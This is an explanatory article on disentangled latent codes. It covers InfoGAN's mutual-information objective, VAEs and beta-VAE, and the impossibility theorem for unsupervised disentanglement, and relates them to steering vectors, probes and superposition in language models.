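# Disentangled latent codes for steering and explaining features in large language models

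## What is a disentangled latent code, and what would one be in a language model?

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones, such as pictures or sentences. Many image generators turn a short list of numbers into a picture. Researchers call this list a latent code because the numbers shape the picture but don't appear in the data. A latent code is disentangled when each number controls one property of the output without changing the others. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, take no such code as input. Researchers would have to find an equivalent in the vectors a model computes to predict the next word, or build one in.

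A generator of handwritten digits might have one dial for slant and another for stroke thickness. Slant and thickness are factors of variation, which are properties that vary independently across examples. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual mathematical model of how such data arise. The process first draws a vector z of latent variables from a distribution P(z), then draws the observation x, here the image, from P(x|z). If the first coordinate of z is slant and the second is thickness, changing the first changes only the digit's slant.

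Suppose the two dials are replaced with two others, one set to slant plus thickness and the other to slant minus thickness. The new generator can draw exactly the same digits, and the two settings still determine the image. But the code is now entangled, because turning the first dial by one unit changes both slant and thickness by half a unit, and a user has to turn both dials together to change slant alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) traces the goal of avoiding such mixtures to a position paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, and dates the fully unsupervised attempts to about 2016. InfoGAN, an image generator from that year, learned separate dials without labels for what each should control.

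### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and passes these vectors through twelve layers, each of which revises them. Within a layer, a self-attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received. The vector a layer computes for a token is called an activation.

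After the last layer the model compares the final activation with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where x is the text so far, λ(x) its final activation, and γ(y) the stored vector of a candidate next token y. The better the two vectors line up, the likelier the token. Training adjusts all the weights so that these probabilities fit real text, and at no point does anyone assign a meaning to any of the 768 coordinates.

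The sentences "The soup tastes wonderful", "The soup tasted wonderful", "The soup tastes awful" and "The soup tasted awful" cover every combination of two factors, tense and sentiment. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated more than 380,000 sentences in a similar way, each labeled for tense, sentiment, voice (active or passive) and subject domain. Researchers can use such labels to look for features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in activation space that is taken to represent a concept, such as past tense.

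One way to test whether an activation h encodes tense is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes h as input. A linear probe computes w · h + b, and training sets the weights w and the offset b so that the result is high for past-tense sentences and low for present-tense ones. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, a weighted sum can extract tense from the activation.

A steering vector goes the other way and changes the activation in order to change the text. The commonest recipe is the difference in means:

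v = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it).

While the model is writing, the experimenter then replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the concept. In their version Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, first rescale v to length one and make α a fixed multiple of the average length of the activations without the concept. Otherwise the same α could be a nudge in one model and a shove in another.

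Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used a similar method in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. For each restaurant-review sentence, they searched for a vector that made GPT-2 write exactly that sentence when added to its activations, with the model's weights frozen. They averaged the vectors for 100 positive sentences and for 100 negative ones, then used the difference between the two averages as a sentiment offset. Adding the offset at strength 1.0 left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, but at 1.5 the model wrote "the desserts were very tasty". Changing positive to negative worked less well. At 1.5, "The taste is excellent!" became a stuttering phrase about bitter taste, and only at 2.0 did it become "the taste is unpleasant". The tense stayed the same in both examples, as it should if the offset changes only sentiment, though two examples are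 weak evidence of this.

Where a vector is added also matters. In the sentence-recovery test, vectors added at every step in layer 6 or 7 scored a perfect 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Vectors added to the initial token embeddings scored 34, and vectors added just before the final comparison with the vocabulary scored under 7.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one fixed vector to many different activations can only work as a dial if a concept corresponds to roughly the same direction in all of them. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage and colleagues gave it, an activation is a weighted sum

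h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …,

in which each wᵢ is the direction of one feature and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text; only the last step, from feature values to activation, is linear. The familiar early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

The formula also shows how a difference in means can pick up an unintended factor. Suppose 90% of the positive reviews in a collection are in the past tense, against 50% of the negative ones. Let a_sent be the direction for sentiment and a_tense the direction for past tense, with each factor taking the value 0 or 1. If nothing else differs on average, the subtraction gives v = a_sent + 0.4 a_tense, so a steering vector meant for sentiment also includes some of the past-tense direction. Balancing tense across the positive and negative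 examples, as in the four soup sentences, removes the a_tense term.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since anyone can say that a feature that turns out not to be linear was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to make each claim about a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts.

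One example of why the choice of feature matters comes from a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white were only 62–75% accurate. When the experimenters relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99%. The model had encoded the information linearly all along, but the experimenters had first tried the wrong labels. A probe for tense or sentiment might fail for the same reason, even if the model encodes the relevant information linearly.

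### Why single neurons make poor dials

The individual coordinates of an activation, often called neurons, seldom work as the units of a disentangled code in language models, though they are the obvious candidates. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

One harmless reason a neuron can respond to more than one feature is rotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features stored at right angles in a plane. If the two directions lie along the neuron axes, each neuron carries one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but no information is lost and the directions remain perpendicular. Turning up a single neuron would then change both features, but someone who knew the two directions could still steer each feature separately.

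Superposition is harder to undo. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

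This crowding makes features interfere with one another. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If each direction has length one, the dot product of any two is −1/2, so increasing one feature by α lowers a simple readout of each of the others by α/2. If only one feature is active, a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero removes the interference. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them.

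Such crowding is worthwhile because any given text contains few of the possible concepts. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, a width on the order of k² log m is enough for linear probes to recover all of them approximately. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. Such a model would have far more features that could serve as controls than it has neurons, and raising one neuron's activation would disturb every feature whose direction has a component along that neuron.

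### Disentangled for reading, disentangled for control

Locatello and colleagues noted in 2019 that no formal definition of disentanglement was widely accepted. For language models, the most useful distinction is between two things one might want from a code.

A representation is disentangled for reading if each coordinate responds to only one factor. For the soup sentences, one coordinate would be high for both sentences with "tasted" and low for both with "tastes". A second coordinate would separate "wonderful" from "awful" regardless of tense.

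A latent code is disentangled for control if changing one coordinate changes one factor of the output and leaves the others unchanged. We test this by intervening on a coordinate. For example, if a model is about to write "The soup tastes awful", raising the past-tense coordinate should make it write "The soup tasted awful". If it writes "The soup tasted fine" instead, the code fails the test because the sentiment changed too, even if the coordinate had indicated tense perfectly until then.

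The first property does not guarantee the second. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that writes a feature into the activation from the probe vector that reads it out, and the two can differ. For example, suppose past tense adds (1, 0) to the activation and positive sentiment adds (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) then reads tense perfectly, because its dot product with the sentiment direction is zero, and the probe (0, 1) reads sentiment perfectly. Some researchers use a probe's weights as the steering vector. In this example, adding (1, −1) to make the text more past-tense also lowers the sentiment reading by one, whereas adding (1, 0) leaves it unchanged.

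Even the right writing direction guarantees little about the finished sentence, because the later layers still have to act on the changed activation. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between the formation of a representation (whether a probe can find the feature) and its use (whether the model's output depends on it). A model might carry a signal for tense that a probe can read but no later layer uses, in which case changing the signal would not affect the output. Mueller and colleagues found features that appeared well separated on their measures of reading but still changed several concepts when steered.

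Some researchers use "disentangle" in a sense different from either of these. Hiramatsu and colleagues say in a footnote that they use it for separating representations into consistent, interpretable features, and not in the strict sense of the older literature on learned representations. Their sense is weaker because a vector can split into parts that all have sensible names while each part still affects several properties of the text.

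### Three places for a code

The most direct way to control a property of a language model's output is to train the model with labels for that property as input. In this method, called conditional generation, developers put a label such as "past, positive" in front of each training sentence, and the model learns to write text that fits the label. The method needs labelled data and provides control only over the properties that someone labelled.

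A code can also be a variable that takes on its meaning during training, without labels. In InfoGAN, the designers choose how many of these variables there are and reward the network for making their values recoverable from the output. People find out afterwards what each variable does. The designers don't directly control whether one comes to represent tense or some blend of tense and sentiment.

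The code can also be a direction found in an already trained model. The difference in means finds such directions from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, need no labels. This route takes comparatively little data, as the 200 review sentences in the work of Subramani and colleagues show, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. But it comes too late to influence how the model stores its concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that while a network is still training, its designers can let interference push it towards less superposition. After training, the overlap between features is fixed, and nobody knows in advance how many features there are to find.

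## How does InfoGAN make each code control one factor?

InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator that dates from 2014, with one extra term in its training objective. This term rewards codes that another network can recover from the image. It doesn't specify which factors the codes should control, such as slant or thickness, but in the published examples the recoverable codes often controlled something people have a name for.

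### The game between generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a contest between two neural networks. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z, called the noise, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is a real image and not one of G's. They compared G to a team of counterfeiters and D to the police. The objective is

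min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average is over real images and the second over noise vectors. Training moves D's weights to raise V, which means outputs near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. It moves G's weights to lower V. G appears only in the second average, so the only way to lower V is to make images that D rates as probably real.

In practice, training alternates between updating D and updating G. Early on, D rejects almost everything G makes, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat there, so the gradient for training G is small. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that G maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point and a stronger gradient at the start.

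For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)),

where p_data and p_G are the distributions of real and generated images. An image three times as common among the real ones as among the generated ones should get 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues put this D* back into V and proved that the lowest value G can reach is −log 4, and that G reaches it only when p_G equals p_data. At that point D outputs ½ for every image.

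The same theorem shows why giving the generator a code c alongside the noise z isn't enough. V depends on G only through the distribution of its images. A generator that ignores c and draws perfect digits from z scores −log 4, the same as an equally good one that uses c to set the slant, so the objective doesn't favor using c. It also doesn't separate factors within the noise, so one coordinate of z can easily change slant, thickness and digit type together.

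### Rewarding a code that the image reveals

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into noise z, which covers whatever the codes leave out, and a latent code c. The designers might specify one code with ten equally likely categories and two that vary evenly between −1 and 1. The program draws each code independently of the others. The new objective is

min_G max_D V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c)),

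where I is mutual information and λ sets how much it counts. Mutual information measures how far seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code:

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x).

H(c) is the entropy of the code, which is the uncertainty before anyone sees the image, and H(c | x) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For ten equally likely categories,

H(c) = −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats,

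a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the generator makes no use of c, the image leaves all 2.30 nats of uncertainty in place and the mutual information is zero. If every image gives its category away, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2.30, the most it can be. There are cases in between. Suppose the ten categories come in pairs and both members of a pair produce the same kinds of image. Each image then narrows the code down to two candidates, H(c | x) is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the mutual information is about 1.61.

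### Replacing the posterior with a network

Computing H(c | x) requires the posterior P(c | x), the probability of each code given the image. Calculating the posterior with Bayes' rule requires the probability that each code produces exactly that image. A GAN can generate images, but it has no formula for this probability.

Chen and colleagues got around the problem by training another network, Q, to predict the code from the image. Start with the definition of mutual information, written as an average over images x from the generator and codes c′ from the true posterior:

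I(c; x) = H(c) + E[log P(c′ | x)].

Now write log P as log Q plus log(P/Q). The average of log(P/Q) under P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how badly Q approximates P, and it is never negative. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller, so

I(c; x) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c′ | x)].

The two sides differ by the divergence we dropped, so the bound gets closer to the true mutual information as Q gets closer to the true posterior.

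This still asks for codes c′ drawn from the posterior, which nobody knows. But suppose the program draws a code c first and then makes an image x from it. Pairs (c, x) made this way have the same distribution as pairs made by taking a generated image and then drawing a code from its posterior. So the code that went in can take the place of c′, and the quantity to maximize becomes

L_I(G, Q) = E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c), where x = G(z, c).

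H(c) is a constant, because the designers fixed the distribution of c. What remains is the usual training objective for a classifier, in this case one that has to name the code behind each image. If Q spreads its probability evenly over the ten categories, log Q is −2.30 and the bound is zero. If Q always gives the correct category a probability of 0.9, log Q is about −0.11 and the bound is about 2.20. The complete InfoGAN objective is

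min_{G,Q} max_D V(D, G) − λ L_I(G, Q).

G and Q share a training objective, whereas G and D have opposing ones. In a single training step, the program might draw category 4 and a noise vector, which G turns into an image. D outputs the probability that the image is real, and Q outputs a probability for each of the ten categories. If Q assigns category 4 a low probability, training adjusts Q's weights to raise it. Training also backpropagates the error through the image's pixels to G and adjusts G's weights so that the next image from category 4 will be easier to tell from the rest. Q trains only on generated images, and its labels are the codes the program drew, so the method needs no human labels.

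In most experiments, Q and D shared all their convolutional layers (the layers that detect strokes, edges and larger shapes) and differed only near the output, so Q added negligible computation. For a continuous code, Q outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. If the standard deviation is fixed, maximizing the reward means minimizing the squared error of Q's estimate. Chen and colleagues found λ = 1 sufficient for categorical codes and typically used smaller values when some codes were continuous.

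### What the codes controlled

The first InfoGAN experiment tested only whether the mutual information would increase. The researchers trained InfoGAN with one ten-way code on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the lower bound on the mutual information quickly rose to about 2.30, its maximum. For comparison, they trained an ordinary GAN in which Q learned to predict the code but G got no reward for making this easy, and they found little mutual information. A low value of the lower bound could also mean that Q predicted the code poorly, so they had to assume that their Q was flexible enough to rule this out. They also acknowledged that a different architecture might use the code without the reward, although they had never seen this happen.

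In the next experiment, the generator received 62 noise variables, a ten-way code c₁ and two continuous codes, c₂ and c₃. The ten-way code mostly came to select the digit, while c₂ came to control its rotation and c₃ its width. Matching each category of c₁ to the digit it mostly produced turned the code into a classifier with a 5% error rate. This required labels only after training, to do the matching and count the errors.

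The 5% figure measures how well c₁ can be read from an image. To test control, Chen and colleagues varied one code in steps, kept the other codes and the noise fixed, and lined up the resulting images in a row. Later papers call this latent traversal. Additional rows use different random values for the fixed inputs, to show whether the code has the same effect each time. In the rows for c₂, digits go from leaning left to leaning right. The effect continued outside the training range, when they varied the code from −2 to 2.

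The InfoGAN paper calls it remarkable that the generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness when it rotated or stretched a digit, which kept the result natural. By the stricter standard that a code should control only one factor, a rotation code that also changes thickness has a side effect. Nobody measured the size of this effect, because people judged the images produced by varying each code by eye.

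The other four image collections received the same treatment, and for these there was no figure like the 5%.

| Images | Codes given to the generator | Factors shown in traversals |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-rendered faces | five continuous | horizontal angle, vertical angle, lighting, wide to narrow |
| 3D-rendered chairs | one continuous, three twenty-way | rotation or width |
| Street View house numbers (SVHN) | four continuous, four ten-way | lighting, the digits next to the central one |
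| CelebA, 200,000 photographs of celebrities | ten ten-way | horizontal angle, glasses, hairstyle, stern to happy |

(The main text of *InfoGAN* gives four categorical codes for the chairs and two continuous ones for the house numbers. The table follows the appendix, whose counts add up to the stated input sizes.)

These results were striking in 2016 because the system Chen and colleagues compared InfoGAN with on faces and chairs needed supervision to learn pose and lighting. That system could not have found the wide-to-narrow factor, which nobody had labeled. In the CelebA experiment, one of InfoGAN's codes turned the head even though no face in the dataset appears in more than one pose.

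For faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues chose each published traversal from five random runs, picking the one that looked most like the earlier supervised result. They also used separate training settings for horizontal angle, vertical angle and lighting, so the images don't show that any single network could control each of the three with its own code.

In the chair experiments, the generator had only one continuous code, whose weight λ was 10 in the settings for rotation and 0.05 in the settings for width. The factor that the code controlled therefore depended on the configuration or the run. The same value of the rotation code could also produce different angles for different types of chair.

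### A recoverable code can still be entangled

Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* that a fully entangled code can have as much mutual information with the image as a disentangled one. For example, suppose digits are either upright or slanted and either thin or thick, with all four combinations equally common, and a generator has two on–off codes. In a clean generator, c₁ sets the slant and c₂ sets the thickness. In a mixed generator, c₁ still sets the slant, but the stroke is thick only when c₁ and c₂ differ, so flipping c₁ changes both slant and thickness.

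The InfoGAN objective gives both generators the same score. Each produces the four kinds of digit equally often, so D can't tell the generators apart. Anyone who knows the rule can recover both codes from any image, so the mutual information is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats in both cases. Locatello and colleagues later proved a much more general result of this kind. Something other than the objective must lead training to the clean solution, such as the network architecture or the designers' choice of codes.

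The choice of codes builds in assumptions about the data. A ten-way code with equal probabilities suits MNIST because there are ten digits and they are about equally common. If 20% of the images were ones, the generator would have to use two of its ten categories for them to match the data, and the other nine digits would have to share the remaining eight. More generally, Chen and colleagues wrote that it is easy to build a perfect generative model with an arbitrarily bad representation, and that an unsupervised method in effect has to guess which tasks its users will care about.

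### How later image generators changed the objective

Lin and colleagues made the traversal part of training. The generator makes two images that share one code and differ at random in the others, and an additional network has to identify the shared code. The generator gets a reward when that network succeeds, which pushes the codes towards effects that are easy to tell apart.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on dSprites, a collection of simple synthetic shapes whose size, rotation and position are known exactly, so the codes can be compared with the true factors. On a common score for this comparison, where 1.0 is perfect, the best published result for the original InfoGAN was 0.59. Changes to the training procedure raised the score to 0.82, and the additional network raised it to 0.88, so most of the gain came from the training changes. The additional network was also weak on its own,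 as scores fell below those of the original InfoGAN when Lin and colleagues left out InfoGAN's mutual-information term.

Their test would not detect the mixed generator from the example above. Two of its images with the same c₁ always have the same slant, while two with the same c₂ either match in both slant and thickness or differ in both. An ideal network could identify the shared code 75% of the time on either this generator or the clean one. The better scores on dSprites suggest that training tends to find disentangled codes, but the objective still doesn't guarantee them. Lin and colleagues also reported that current methods could not disentangle full three-dimensional rotations, where the result depends on the order of the turns, or positions that vary by angle and distance from a center.

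In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) addressed this gap more directly by adding two assumptions about what people find easy to interpret. They assumed that a code should affect a limited area of the image, as a code for a fringe of hair should affect the top of a face, and that the change along each code should be visually simple. They illustrated the second assumption with a model that had one code for wall color and one for floor color. They rotated the two axes to mix the colors, then added up how much the picture changed along an axis, using a network that approximates how different two images look. The total was lowest when the axis changed only one color. The mixed digit generator would therefore have a higher total than the clean one, since flipping c₁ changes two things at once.

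The same measure can replace some of the judging by eye. Zhu and colleagues used it to rank 1,800 trained models and compared the ranking with four scores that use the true factors. Among models with more than four active codes, the rank correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.72. Across all the models, they were only 0.15 to 0.49, because a model can score well by encoding just a few of the factors. No such measure can determine, for example, whether users want colors described by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness, because unsupervised training includes no information about which they prefer.

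InfoGAN increases mutual information without limiting it. *IB-GAN* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2021) adds a limit. The generator's input first passes through a noisy intermediate layer, and training penalizes the amount of information that gets through. The image can't reveal more about the input than this layer does, so the penalty limits the mutual information while the original term still increases it. Jeon and colleagues also judged InfoGAN less effective than the 2016 traversals suggest, saying that it learns independent factors well on simple datasets like MNIST but struggles on CelebA and the 3D chairs.

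Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness as plain GANs. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2023) explain in *InfoDiffusion* that a powerful diffusion model can produce good images without using an added code. To fix this, they add a mutual-information term to the objective, taken from InfoGAN and a related method.

*CoFi-UCGen* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still uses this idea. It trains an encoder to recover the code from the image and penalizes the squared error, which the paper shows also maximizes a lower bound on mutual information. The coarse code consists of bits, five in the main experiments, each of which shifts its own segment of the generator's input. On photographs of flowers, images with the same bits tended to have similar colors. The paper describes how its method differs from InfoGAN but does not compare the two experimentally.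 It also offers a proof that each bit has its own independent direction. The proof concerns the distribution of the input, which Li and colleagues designed, and does not establish which property of a flower each bit will control.

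## Why can data alone not decide which codes are the right ones?

The clean and mixed digit generators scored equally under InfoGAN's objective, so it could not distinguish them. Variational autoencoders, the main alternative for learning codes without labels, have the same problem. Locatello and colleagues proved that it affects every method that uses only unlabelled examples and makes no further assumptions.

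### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns a code by compressing each image and rebuilding it. An encoder network takes an image x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. The program draws a code z from the bell curves that these numbers describe, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct x from z. Training maximizes

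E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes and p(z), the prior, is a fixed distribution in which every coordinate is an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it acts as a charge for storing information about the image. For one coordinate it comes to ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate that ignores the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1 and costs nothing, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 costs about 3.81 nats.

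Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the second term by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

"beta-VAE: Learning Basic Visual Concepts with a Constrained Variational Framework" argues that when a penalty weighted by β limits how much information a code can carry, the most efficient way to describe images with independent factors is to give each factor its own coordinate. The test used dSprites, a set of 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares. A linear classifier had to identify which factor pairs of images shared from the differences between their codes. It was right 99.23% of the time for β = 4, against 61.58% for a plain VAE and 73.5% for InfoGAN. But the reconstructions were often blurrier, and a high β could lose factors that change only a few pixels.

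Averaged over all images, the second term splits into two parts, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) show in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first part is the mutual information between image and code, so β-VAE penalizes the quantity that InfoGAN rewards. Yet both methods found chair width and the direction a face points, so mutual information can hardly be what separates the factors. The second part pushes the codes towards independence, but Higgins and colleagues warned that independent codes need not be disentangled. They had often found codes that matched factors people recognize, but they said that nothing guaranteed this.

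### The impossibility theorem

A model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine its latent variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. If one variable controls slant and another controls thickness, swapping their order is harmless, but mixing them so that each changes both slant and thickness is not.

Suppose slant z₁ and thickness z₂ follow independent standard bell curves, as in the VAE's prior. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

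u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new code has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. This means (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A second decoder can rotate the new codes back and then apply the first decoder. It produces each digit image with the same probability as the first, but raising u₂ by 1 increases both slant and thickness by about 0.71. We therefore cannot tell from the images, however many we have, which pair of codes produced them.

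This version of the trick relies on the two-dimensional bell curve being round. If the codes are uniform, as InfoGAN's continuous codes are, their values fill a square. Rotating the square gives a diamond. The range of one rotated code then depends on the value of the other, so the two are no longer independent.

Locatello and colleagues showed that a curved version works for any independent continuous codes. Their Theorem 1 takes d > 1 codes with a density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, for which

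P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u, and
∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

The first condition means that f(z) has the same distribution as z. The second means that changing any one of the old codes changes all of the new ones, so the two sets are completely entangled with each other.

The proof constructs f by converting each code to its percentile, and each percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve. It then applies a rotation (or a reflection) that mixes all the coordinates, and reverses the conversions. Suppose the codes are slant and thickness, both uniform between 0 and 1, with values 0.9 and 0.5. The matching bell-curve values are 1.28 and 0, a 45-degree rotation turns both into 0.91, and converting back gives new codes of 0.82 and 0.82. If thickness rises to 0.6 while slant stays the same, both new codes change, to 0.77 and 0.86. Other angles give other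 functions, so there are infinitely many.

Suppose a method learns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. The same data could have come from f(z), and with respect to f(z) the representation is entangled. More data can't help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where some simple classifiers are sure to reach the best possible accuracy as labelled examples accumulate. The theorem assumes independent codes, though the researchers expected a similar result for dependent ones. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves more broadly that a VAE is unidentifiable whenever its prior does not depend on an additional observed variable.

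With extra assumptions, data can sometimes determine which codes are right. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, tries to recover independent sources from mixtures, such as separate voices from several microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are identifiable. The linear assumption rules out the curved functions in the theorem, and rotating non-Gaussian sources leaves detectable traces in the data, such as the corners of the diamond. ICA researchers had already shown in 1999 that the sources are not generally identifiable without the linear assumption.

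### The same tie with on–off codes

The theorem does not cover on/off codes, because they have no density, but counting is enough for them. For example, suppose the four soup sentences from the beginning are equally common. The sentiment code is 1 for positive, and the tense code is 1 for past. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when its two inputs differ.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Tense | Sentiment XOR tense |
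|---|---|---|---|
| The soup tastes awful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The soup tasted awful | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The soup tastes wonderful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The soup tasted wonderful | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pairs (sentiment, tense) and (sentiment, sentiment XOR tense) each take all four of their possible values once. Each pair therefore consists of two fair, independent bits, and both have the same mutual information with the text, so they get the same score under InfoGAN's objective, as the two digit generators did.

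The mixed pair also shows that what a code tracks can differ from what changes when it is flipped. The first code tracks sentiment perfectly and ignores tense, but flipping it while the second code stays fixed changes both, turning "The soup tastes awful" into "The soup tasted wonderful". The second code depends on both sentiment and tense, but flipping it while the first stays fixed changes only the tense.

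There are 24 ways to assign the four two-bit codes to the four sentences, and all get the same score. Each bit stands for one factor in only eight of them. With three fair factors and eight kinds of sentence, this is true of 48 of the 40,320 possible assignments.

Uneven frequencies can break this tie. If 60% of the sentences were positive and, independently, 70% were in the past tense, the four kinds of sentence would make up 42%, 28%, 18% and 12% of the text. Codes drawn at 60/40 and 70/30 could then match the text only in the clean way. But the designer would have to choose those proportions in advance, which requires already knowing something about the factors. If sentiment were split 50/50 instead, the pair (sentiment XOR tense, tense) would still tie with the clean one.

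### Twelve thousand trained models

The fact that entangled codes can fit the data as well as disentangled ones might not matter if training usually found the disentangled ones. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six methods, all VAE variants with a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They did not test InfoGAN. They trained each method on seven image collections, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine random choices such as the network's starting weights. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten codes. They used six metrics to compare the codes with the true factors.

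On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength scored better than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. No method was consistently best.

The penalties generally reduced the correlation between codes sampled from the encoder. But researchers usually take the encoder's mean μ as the representation, and for most of the methods the means became more correlated as the penalty increased.

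A practitioner could handle this much variation by training 50 models and keeping the best, but would need a way to identify it without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective and an estimate of the dependence between codes, and found no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. They also chose the method and penalty strength on one image collection and used them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% if the metric changed too. The figure was 80.7% on the same collection with the same metric, where the choice had used the labels.

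The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look*, covers more than 14,000 models and adds photographs of a robotic arm. Its conclusions about label-free training are the same. All the metrics in these studies can only be computed when the true factors are known, and nobody has a complete list of those for ordinary text.

### Why training still often finds recognizable codes

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but real images come from a world with a particular structure, and real networks learn some functions more easily than others. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged in their commentary that some models may naturally learn the true factors instead of a blend. An inductive bias is anything in a model or training method that favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well. It is useful only if it matches the way the data arose.

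One such bias in VAEs comes from the encoder, which outputs a separate standard deviation for each code and so can't represent correlations between its errors in two codes. Suppose an image determines slant to within 0.1 and thickness to within 0.5. If the codes are slant and thickness, two separate bell curves describe this uncertainty well. If the codes are 45-degree blends of the two, their errors are strongly correlated, and even the best pair of separate curves makes the VAE's objective about 0.96 nats worse for that image. Rotating the codes doesn't change the prior, so this difference comes from the encoder's restriction. When an image determines both factors equally precisely, the difference disappears and the objective no longer favors either set of codes.

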